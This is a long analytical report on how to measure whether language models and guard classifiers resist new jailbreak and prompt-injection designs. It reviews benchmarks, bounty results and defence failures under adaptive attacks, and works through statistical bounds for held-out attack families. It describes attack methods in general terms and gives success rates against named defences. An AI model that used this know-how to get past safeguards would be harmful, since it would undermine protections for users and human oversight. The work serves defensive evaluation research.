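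The same results show that resistance to known attacks can be uneven. An attack tuned to make the model begin by agreeing succeeded on over 90% of HarmBench requests against every older model, but on 5% or fewer against o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It still worked at least 95% of the time on two other newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. This split is more consistent with some developers having dealt with this particular attack than with a general improvement across the industry. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates are historical.

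### Training on the benchmark deliberately

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of contamination by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B directly on HarmBench and then running the 13 attacks. The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests. On HarmBench, it still averaged 32.1% against the fine-tuned models, compared with 19.8% against the two best newer models, so the researchers argue that exposure to the benchmark can't fully explain how well the newer models did.

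If the figures are right, they suggest that training on one set of requests helps nearly as much with another. But the results probably contain a copying error, because the fine-tuned Mistral's success rates on HarmBench are identical to the fine-tuned Qwen's on the new requests in all 13 rows.

If the Qwen figures are the mistaken copy, the only usable comparison is Mistral, where attack success fell by about 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new requests. About half of the apparent protection would then be specific to the benchmark. If the Mistral figures are the mistaken copy, no model with usable results on both sets shows less protection on the new requests, and Qwen shows more. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the 26.1 figure.

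Fine-tuning two small models also gives only limited evidence about o1-mini. A large company's safety training uses far more data, and a model with a different starting point might gain more or less from exposure to the benchmark.

### From a perfect score to zero

The largest drop comes from a test of detectors, which are classifiers built to spot attacks. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their company's detector with several others. One of the others, protectai-v2, scored perfectly on a set of 50 prompts but zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

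The score is F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = (2 × caught) / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

It is 1 when a detector makes no mistakes and 0 when it catches nothing.

The two sets of prompts test for different things. The first contains jailbreaks, harmless prompts and prompt injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions). The second, as Young's study also describes it, consists of 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A plain request can be harmful without being a jailbreak. "Which tools cut down a stop sign?", for example, contains no role-play, code or demand to ignore the rules. A detector built to find attacks could reasonably let it through and leave the chat model to refuse.

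protectai-v2 flagged none of the 100 harmful requests and about one of the harmless ones. This is more or less what one would expect if it looks for the form of an attack and found none. It would be a bad choice for filtering harmful content, but its zero isn't evidence about new attacks, since the test didn't contain any.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. A language model generated the 50 prompts, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public. With so few prompts, a detector that misclassifies one in 20 on average would still have about an 8% chance of classifying all 50 correctly.

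There is a further problem with the zero. The researchers say that they ranked the detectors by the best F1 that each could reach at any threshold, the threshold being the score above which a detector flags a prompt. But with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives

F1 = (2 × 100) / (2 × 100 + 0 + 100) ≈ 0.667

With the best threshold, any detector can score at least as well on this set as one that flags everything, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. The company's own detector, GuardNet, had its threshold adjusted to suit the test, yet it scored only 0.714, not far above the score for flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests. On the 50 prompts, GuardNet had scored 0.92 after a similar search for the best threshold and 0.77 at the usual setting.

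### Leaving out a dataset or a family

Prompts from the same dataset often share a style, source or format. An ordinary test mixes the datasets and sets aside some prompts at random, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Leaving a whole dataset out of training makes the test harder. According to Neves and colleagues, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the ordinary test can inflate the area under the curve, a common measure of detection, by up to 8.4 points compared with leaving out one dataset at a time.

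GuardNet's development gives a rough idea of how much a detector depends on what its training data covered. The first version did well on prompts similar to its training data but had an F1 of 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen. Adding several datasets raised the F1 on unseen prompts to 0.87 with the same kind of network. The company later had to remove some sources for licensing reasons, and the score fell by about 0.16. Longer training on the remaining examples evidently didn't replace the missing ones, since it recovered only 0.02. The removed datasets differed in language and style as well as in kind of attack, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of covering fewer kinds of attack.

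A detector tested on a held-out dataset may still face kinds of attack it was trained on, since two datasets collected from different websites can both be full of role-play. Holding out an attack family avoids that overlap, but the held-out attacks may come from the same collection as the training examples and share their layout or stock phrases. The detector may be able to identify the attacks from those features alone.

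Attack families can share cues even when they come from different collections. Many prompt-leakage attacks, which try to make a model reveal its system prompt, mention instructions or the system prompt directly, and so do many prompt injections. A detector trained on prompt injections but not on prompt-leakage attacks could therefore have very high recall on the latter, meaning it catches nearly all of them, by reacting to that vocabulary. Shared cues may also have helped the small classifier described earlier catch closely related types of jailbreak.

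High recall on a held-out family also means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall on every family, old or new. Neves and colleagues note that some well-known detectors catch most attacks but correctly pass as few as 5% to 35% of harmless prompts. For prompt leakage, a good control would be harmless questions with the same vocabulary, such as a developer asking how to write a good system prompt. If the detector flags those as well, it has learned to detect a topic, and its success on the held-out family is no reason to expect it to catch an attack that uses different words.

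## Do defences hold when attackers design against them?

Most published defences fail once skilled attackers study them and have enough tries. The best-guarded commercial systems have withstood thousands of hours of attempts, but some attackers have beaten those too. Much of these systems' strength comes from the classifiers around the model, so the results are weak evidence about safety training.

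### What a fixed set of attacks can't measure

Suppose a company tests a guard model by putting the stop sign question into 100 known disguises. The guard blocks 99 of them every time and always misses the other one. The test gives an attack success rate of 1%, but anyone who discovers the missed disguise can succeed every time. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, the test measures

fixed-set rate = average of s(a) over the attacks in the set

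whereas a persistent attacker achieves

adaptive rate = highest s(a) among the attacks that person can find

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence under test. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks puts no upper limit on the success rate of adaptive attacks, because the set may not include the best attack. Leaving an attack family out of training doesn't solve this, because the tester still picks the held-out attacks without looking for a weakness in that particular defence.

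Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test every defence with adaptive attacks. People in computer security normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, and call it robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably beat it. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where variants of simple attacks kept beating published defences. They also accept that a failed attack never proves a defence robust, since a better attacker might succeed.

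The word "adaptive" covers a wide range. A program may simply revise its prompt after each refusal, as PAIR does, without knowing anything about the defence. Or the attacker may have read how the defence works and looked for what it misses. Even simple revision seems to matter on recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, which covered 7,826 harmful requests, fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept revising their prompts. (Such attacks also get more tries, which would raise their success rates even if the revisions were useless.)

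### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO's developers tuned a passage of text until known attacks failed when it was added to the prompt. Two automated attacks got past RPO on 98% and 96% of HarmBench requests. An automated attack got past Circuit Breakers on 100%.

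The Circuit Breakers result matters more here because the method changes the model itself and, in tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, did well on attack families left out of training. Nasr and colleagues may have attacked a different model, but a defence can evidently do well on held-out families and still fail completely against an attacker who has studied it.

Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks, which doesn't generalise to new ones. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers poorly, because Zhang and colleagues used no attack prompts in training when they got their good results with it. The method may have failed for another reason.

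The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. They had a description of each defence and could see the probabilities the model gave to its words. They also made at least 160 attempts per request, so persistence alone could account for a lot of their success. An automated judge helped to guide the attacks, so some might have fooled the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

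The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email that a model reads for its user. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the results clearly show what a fixed test can miss. The table covers seven of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack used a single standard template, and the adaptive attack could make up to 800 tries per scenario.

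| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
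| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never worked, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with only the fixed attack could have measured a success rate of 0% and wrongly credited the defence.

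The remaining three defences did no better. The reported success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was 2%, but it rose to 96% under adaptive attack. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel, which hides a secret in a test prompt to detect tampering, originally caught almost all attacks. Under adaptive attack, the model it guarded carried out the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

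Nasr and colleagues call most of the combinations "completely broken" and say the prompting defences add nothing. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect more runs would raise the lower success rates, and they may be right, since results varied a lot from run to run. PIGuard offered the most protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the median number of tries before a first success from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by almost half.

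None of this required a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the results of their automated search on AgentDojo that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. The search apparently stayed at the second, third and fourth levels of the five-level scale, rewording, modifying or combining known attacks. An attack can therefore be adaptive without being structurally new, and a model that withstands adaptive versions of known attacks might still fail against an unknown one.

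### People and automated attacks

People can invent attacks that a program wouldn't try, so Nasr and colleagues also ran a prompt-injection contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know whether a defence was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

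This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A large crowd beat one automated run, but the contest doesn't show that a typical expert would.

The contest also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it, but participants still found 69 successful attacks against MELON. With the PromptGuard detector, the share on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, though the detector probably didn't help the attackers. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions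 of it, and each one counted as another success.

The listed share for GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector is 0.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that participants beat every challenge. The discrepancy might be due to rounding or to a stricter criterion, since an attack counts towards those shares only if the model also finished the user's own task.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against attackers who were free to invent their own attacks. These classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples, which a language model writes from a list of rules about what is allowed. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. The versions tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they aren't designed to block the stop sign question.

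Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for breaking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

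Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The first figure reflects Claude's safety training, which blocked only 14% of the attacks by itself. Many of these attacks were among the most effective known, so this is not a typical rate. The 4.4% is a good result for the classifiers, but on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic had also trained them on prompts rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts.

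A public demo in February 2025 was less predictable. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, and four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, attributes this jailbreak to a bug bounty, but it came from the demo.)

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. The older system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, and further testing revealed attacks that exploited the separation. The newer versions judge the answer together with the prompt. The final one also has a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations and refers suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. Paid attackers tried four versions, each with eight forbidden questions:

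| Version | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| The same in two stages, to save cost | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's answer on a list of required details. In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no one got the final version to answer all eight questions at that level.

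Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four because it had the fewest serious successes per attempt. It is probably better than the oldest, but the evidence that it beats the two-stage version is weak. If attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts at the two-stage version's rate would produce 1.7 serious successes on average, and no more than one almost half the time. The bounties also differed in pay, half of their questions and the Claude model behind the classifiers.

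The classifiers no longer seem to block many ordinary conversations. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. However, the drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older system, which flagged 0.073%. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may notice refusals more than other people.

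The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards, later reported universal jailbreaks of classifiers deployed by both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, does not specify which generation of Anthropic's system the institute tested.

### Hours, pay and access

The total hours spent attacking a system are a poor guide to how long one determined person would need to break it. If 170 people spend ten hours each, the total is 1,700 hours, the same as if 17 people spend a hundred hours each. The one serious attack on Cunningham and colleagues' final version took 30 hours to develop, and only people in the smaller group would work that long. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the version before the two-stage one took 100 hours.

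The hours are also estimates. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the total for the final version from usage logs, and attackers reported their own development times. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours come to nearly two a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on one another rather than new ideas.

The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days of the 2025 demo, and all four successes came on the last two days. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, the defence would again have appeared to hold.

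Prize money affects who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the demo, which might have contributed to the late successes, though the extra time might explain them just as well. The later bounties had maximum rewards of between $25,000 and $35,000. For the two-stage and final versions, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that answered fewer questions. This makes sense if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but it gives people less reason to report an attack that works on six questions. The number of those attacks is the paper's main measure of robustness.

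In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned its bounty into an ongoing private programme. The larger prize should attract more skilled attackers, but keeping the programme private limits how many people can try.

In some ways, these tests made attacking easier than it would be in practice. In the demo, an automated grader told participants almost at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its real services, it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off. A bounty on the classifiers also leaves Anthropic's other protections mostly untested, including offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response.

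Other features made the bounty harder for attackers. Participants reached the guarded model through an ordinary interface, while some of the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* had a fuller view of the model. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system. A company that withholds those details learns how well the system resists outsiders, but perhaps not how well it resists a former employee or someone who has worked out the design.

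The attackers' skill may matter more than any of this. Nobody in the bounty got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### What counts as a success

Cunningham and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" in two senses. They define it as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in an area. But when they report that nobody found one for the final version, they mean that no attack got answers to all eight questions. The one serious attack got answers to at least six, so it would arguably count under the general definition.

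The demo's result also depended on how success was defined. Four participants got detailed answers to every question, but two of them used attacks that didn't meet the contest's criteria for being universal. A third was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and make considerable changes for some other questions. The demo therefore produced one, two or four successes, depending on the standard. Each count is defensible. A reusable attack is the most dangerous sort because less skilled people can use it too, but someone who wants only one answer doesn't need a universal attack.

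Requiring detailed answers also matters because getting past a defence can make a model worse at the task. Without an attack, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks similar to those that had evaded the older classifiers. Checking only for refusals would miss this loss, but a very strict judge might dismiss an answer that still contains something dangerous.

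Similar disagreements continue with newer models. SecurityWeek reported that somebody claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such claims and denials are weak evidence unless both sides state which answers would count as a jailbreak.

### Attacks on the model without its guards

Bounties on systems with guards such as classifiers can't isolate the effect of safety training, which has to be tested without the guards. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers across different Claude models on the grounds that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is.

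OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes such tests. One used a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused most of them and did better than its predecessors.

The comparison with earlier models favours Astra, as OpenAI partly acknowledges, because the prompts were designed to defeat those models or similar ones. A new model could look more robust on such prompts just by being different. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company built those tests in the same way, some of that gap probably has the same cause.

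OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its claim that Astra is much more robust partly on external jailbreak testing, but gives no separate figures for the outside testers. The system card does report a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests, Gray Swan estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were prompt injections, though, and the tested version of Astra had safeguards switched on.

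OpenAI's test with multi-turn attackers is closer to what is needed. These attackers read Astra's answers and change their approach in response, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt within the attacker's budget. The guards were off, and OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence that Astra's robustness generalises, because the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

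Leaving an attacker out of training is promising and avoids several of the problems with fixed sets, but it doesn't necessarily leave out an attack family. Two attacker models can search very differently and still both write role-play attacks. For this to be a held-out family test, the training attackers must never have produced the kinds of attack that appeared in the test.

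## What evidence would show that a model resists new attack designs?

Strong evidence would come from combining two tests. The first uses whole families of attacks that, according to the training records, were absent from the model's training. In the second, skilled people who know how the defence works try to invent their own attacks, and the tester reports how much time and access they had. Even perfect results would support a fairly narrow claim, because both tests include only attacks that somebody thought of.

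### Six kinds of test

Testers have at least six ways to give a model attacks that are new to it. The table lists them roughly in order of how strong the evidence from a good result can be.

| Test | What a good result can establish | False conclusion it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of prompts | The model handles more prompts like those in training | It recognises harm, when it may only recognise the prompts' style |
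| Unseen variants | Refusals extend to altered versions of a known attack | It would also resist a different family |
| Held-out families | Training on some families protects against other known ones | Families nobody has invented will resemble the known ones |
| Attacks published after training ended | The model resists ideas that became public later | Its developer had never trained on anything similar |
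| Private attacks | The model has not just memorised the test prompts | The ideas behind the prompts are new |
| Open-ended invention with a stated budget | These attackers found no way through with this access and effort | Nobody else would |

A random split is the weakest test because a model can pass it by recognising a familiar source or disguise, such as the road crew story. Unseen variants, like those Peng and colleagues used, make a harder test, but they still belong to known attack families.

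A held-out family test is the first on the list to provide evidence about attacks that work differently, but that evidence can be weaker than it looks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. When the researchers left out one attack family at a time, the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, the main evaluation has only four families, all with the same goal, so their prompts may share vocabulary. Much of the harmless text, such as maths problems, looks nothing like an attack. One component of the detector had also been trained on a broad range of known leakage attempts, so a family left out of another component's training may not have been new to the whole system.

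Attacks published after training ended are biased differently, because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked on some model. They are probably more effective than the average new attack, which makes them a demanding test.

Private attacks deserve their high ranking only if their designers tried to make them work differently from known attacks. The MLCommons attacks are secret but come from known classes, so a good test on a held-out attack family could be more informative about new designs. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, so Maple and colleagues keep the full evidence and show it to authorised auditors.

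Having testers invent their own attacks is the only test here that doesn't need a list of attacks prepared in advance. Testers need to report how much work they did, since "no jailbreak found" could be the result of an afternoon's work or a year's.

### Counting families instead of prompts

Suppose a model resists all 1,200 prompts in a test. If each prompt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n independent trials without a success, that gives

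upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 1,200 independent prompts gets a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.25%. Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend benchmarks of modest size. With no harmful answers, 299 independent prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with the same confidence.

But suppose the 1,200 prompts come from 12 attack families with 100 prompts each. If the road crew story gets an answer to the stop sign question, it will probably work for the bus pass question too. There are therefore only 12 trials for estimating how likely another family is to beat the model, and with n = 12, the bound is 22%. If 22% of families could beat the model, 12 families chosen at random would still all fail about 5% of the time.

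Between these two extremes, testers can calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of an average of m related observations as

variance = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one observation and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. The second bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the total number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With 100 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and 1,200 / 50.5 is about 24.

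| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 110 | about 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 24 | about 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

(The two middle bounds are approximate, because the effective sample size describes the precision of an average and not the chance of a run of failures.)

Adding prompts to the same families barely helps when the correlation within families is 0.5. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts per family would raise the effective sample size from 23.8 to 24.0. Doubling the number of families while keeping 100 prompts in each would raise it to 47.5.

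The correlation varies greatly between studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, had 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. Because answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, they held only as much information as about 407 independent answers. In the human preference data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined, correlation within prompts made almost no difference. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a jailbreak test with no successes, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 within each family of attacks and count families instead of individual attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this limiting case, in which each group counts as a single observation.

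If some attacks do succeed, the usual corrections for grouped data still give error bars that are too narrow with only 12 families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways to calculate error bars for grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups was accurate across the sample sizes tested.

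Even a count of 12 attacks may overstate the evidence, because the list might include near-duplicates, such as PAIR and TAP, and contain only eight or nine independent ideas. Reusing the same requests across attacks also makes the results less independent. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark repeatedly transforms a fairly small set of requests.

The 22% bound also assumes that the tester drew the 12 families at random from all the families the model will face. Nobody can do that, because some of them don't exist yet.

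### Estimating what testers have missed

The attacks that people have found can provide some information about those they have missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next insect they catch is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next one is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number observed

Suppose testers collect 200 successful attacks and sort them by mechanism. If eight mechanisms appear only once, the chance that the next successful attack uses an unseen mechanism is about 8/200, or 4%.

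To see why this works, let mechanism i account for a share pᵢ of successful attacks. The chance that it is absent from 200 attacks and then appears in the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)²⁰⁰. Summing over all mechanisms gives the chance that the next attack uses an unseen one. The expected number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by 200, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)¹⁹⁹. The two sums are almost identical, so dividing the number of mechanisms seen once by 200 estimates the chance that the next attack uses an unseen mechanism.

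The estimate is rough with so few attacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formal guarantee that, with N independent observations, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 attacks and 95% confidence, this comes to about 36 percentage points, so the guaranteed range runs from zero to 40%. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution.

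Even if each successful attack had exactly a 4% chance of using an unseen mechanism, the chance of at least one such mechanism in the next 50 successful attacks would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The estimate also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, how many unseen mechanisms remain or how dangerous they are.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program sends software huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. A 12-hour run on an image library produced 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

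Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapted the idea to testing AI systems before release. A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops at the first good number may only have been lucky, but the paper's upper bound remains valid whenever the developer stops. The bound requires independent test inputs, drawn either from the distribution the system will meet in use or from one that differs from it in a known way.

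Adversaries violate this requirement because they choose their attacks. If somebody publishes a list of known mechanisms, an attacker can look for one that isn't on it. The chance that the attacker's next success uses a new mechanism could then be far above 4%. Böhme excludes a similar case from the framework: tools designed to follow a new path with every input.

Copying creates the opposite error. If the eight people with unique attacks each submit theirs a second time, there are 208 successes and no mechanism seen exactly once. The estimate drops from 4% to zero, even though nobody has tried anything new. This could easily happen in a contest or on a website where people share jailbreaks.

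Attackers also learn from their successes. Similarly, the fuzzer in Böhme's example built new inputs from those that had reached new paths. After several hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but then it rose sharply and had reached 5,392 by the end of a week. Böhme found that such surges became rarer as the search went on, but they might not become rarer with people, who can keep getting new ideas, or with a model that keeps changing.

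The result also depends on how testers sort the attacks. The same 200 attacks would probably count as fewer distinct mechanisms under the four top-level families of the MLCommons tree than under its 17 detailed ones. Li and colleagues allow a developer to count a failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. This makes sense for a simple fix, such as blocking a command. But the developer would often have to try an attack to learn whether safety training prevents it, which comes close to defining new attacks by their success.

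A high Good–Turing estimate is still a good reason to keep searching for attacks, but a low one isn't enough reason to stop unless future attacks will come from the same source as past ones.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the problem of unforeseen attacks before chat models became common. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) pointed out that most defences had been tested only on attacks like those used in training, usually small changes to pixels. They added four attacks that simulated fog or snow, covered parts of the image with patterned noise, or altered its compressed form. They asked others to use these attacks only for testing, not for training.

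The study trained 48 models against eight attacks. A score of 100 against an attack roughly means that a model did as well as one trained against that attack. The table covers models trained against a standard attack that limits how far any pixel can change. The unforeseen attacks include the four new ones, an attack that warps the image, and another kind of pixel change.

| Strength of the attack in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
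| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training improved protection against both the trained attack and the unforeseen ones. But beyond a strength of about 8, protection against unforeseen attacks got worse, while protection against the trained attack barely fell. A developer who tested only against the trained attack would have chosen a strength of 16 and lost some protection against the others. Lower accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fully explain the loss, because a model trained on a different pixel attack scored 50.5 on the unforeseen attacks even though its accuracy on ordinary images was only 68.3%.

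Kang and colleagues also found that a weak version of an attack can make a model look more resistant than it is. One model seemed to resist slightly warped images but failed when the warping was stronger. A stronger jailbreak attack might involve more attempts or a more skilled attacker, so a test on a held-out family of attacks should include more than one level of effort.

A later study, *Not So Robust After All* (2023), found that protection held reasonably well against some variations of familiar attacks. It treats an attack type missing from training as the important test of generalisation. The comparison with language models has limits, since jailbreaks are more varied than image distortions and harder to score. Six unforeseen attacks is also a small number by the reasoning above. But the image research shows that researchers can measure protection against unforeseen attacks separately,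 and that it can fall while the score on familiar attacks improves.

### Ruling out other explanations

If a held-out family fails to beat a model, the safety training may not be the reason. Five controls help to rule out other explanations:

- **Harmless requests in the same attack form.** These show whether the model is only refusing the disguise. Maple and colleagues also recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores.
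- **A check that the model understood the input.** The harmless requests help here too, especially if their answers are known, and the tester can also have the model restate the request.
- **A baseline.** The tester should send the same requests with no attack and with the same number of attempts. The attacks should also be tried on a comparison model with ordinary refusal training.
- **Several judges.** They should work in different ways, and people should read a sample of the answers, including some that no judge flagged.
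- **Disclosure of what training contained.** The developer should list the attack families used in safety training, in red-teaming and in training any guard models. If it won't publish the data, an independent auditor could search it.

The comparison model matters because some attacks are too weak to reveal anything. Kaur writes the evidence from one failed attack as a ratio:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

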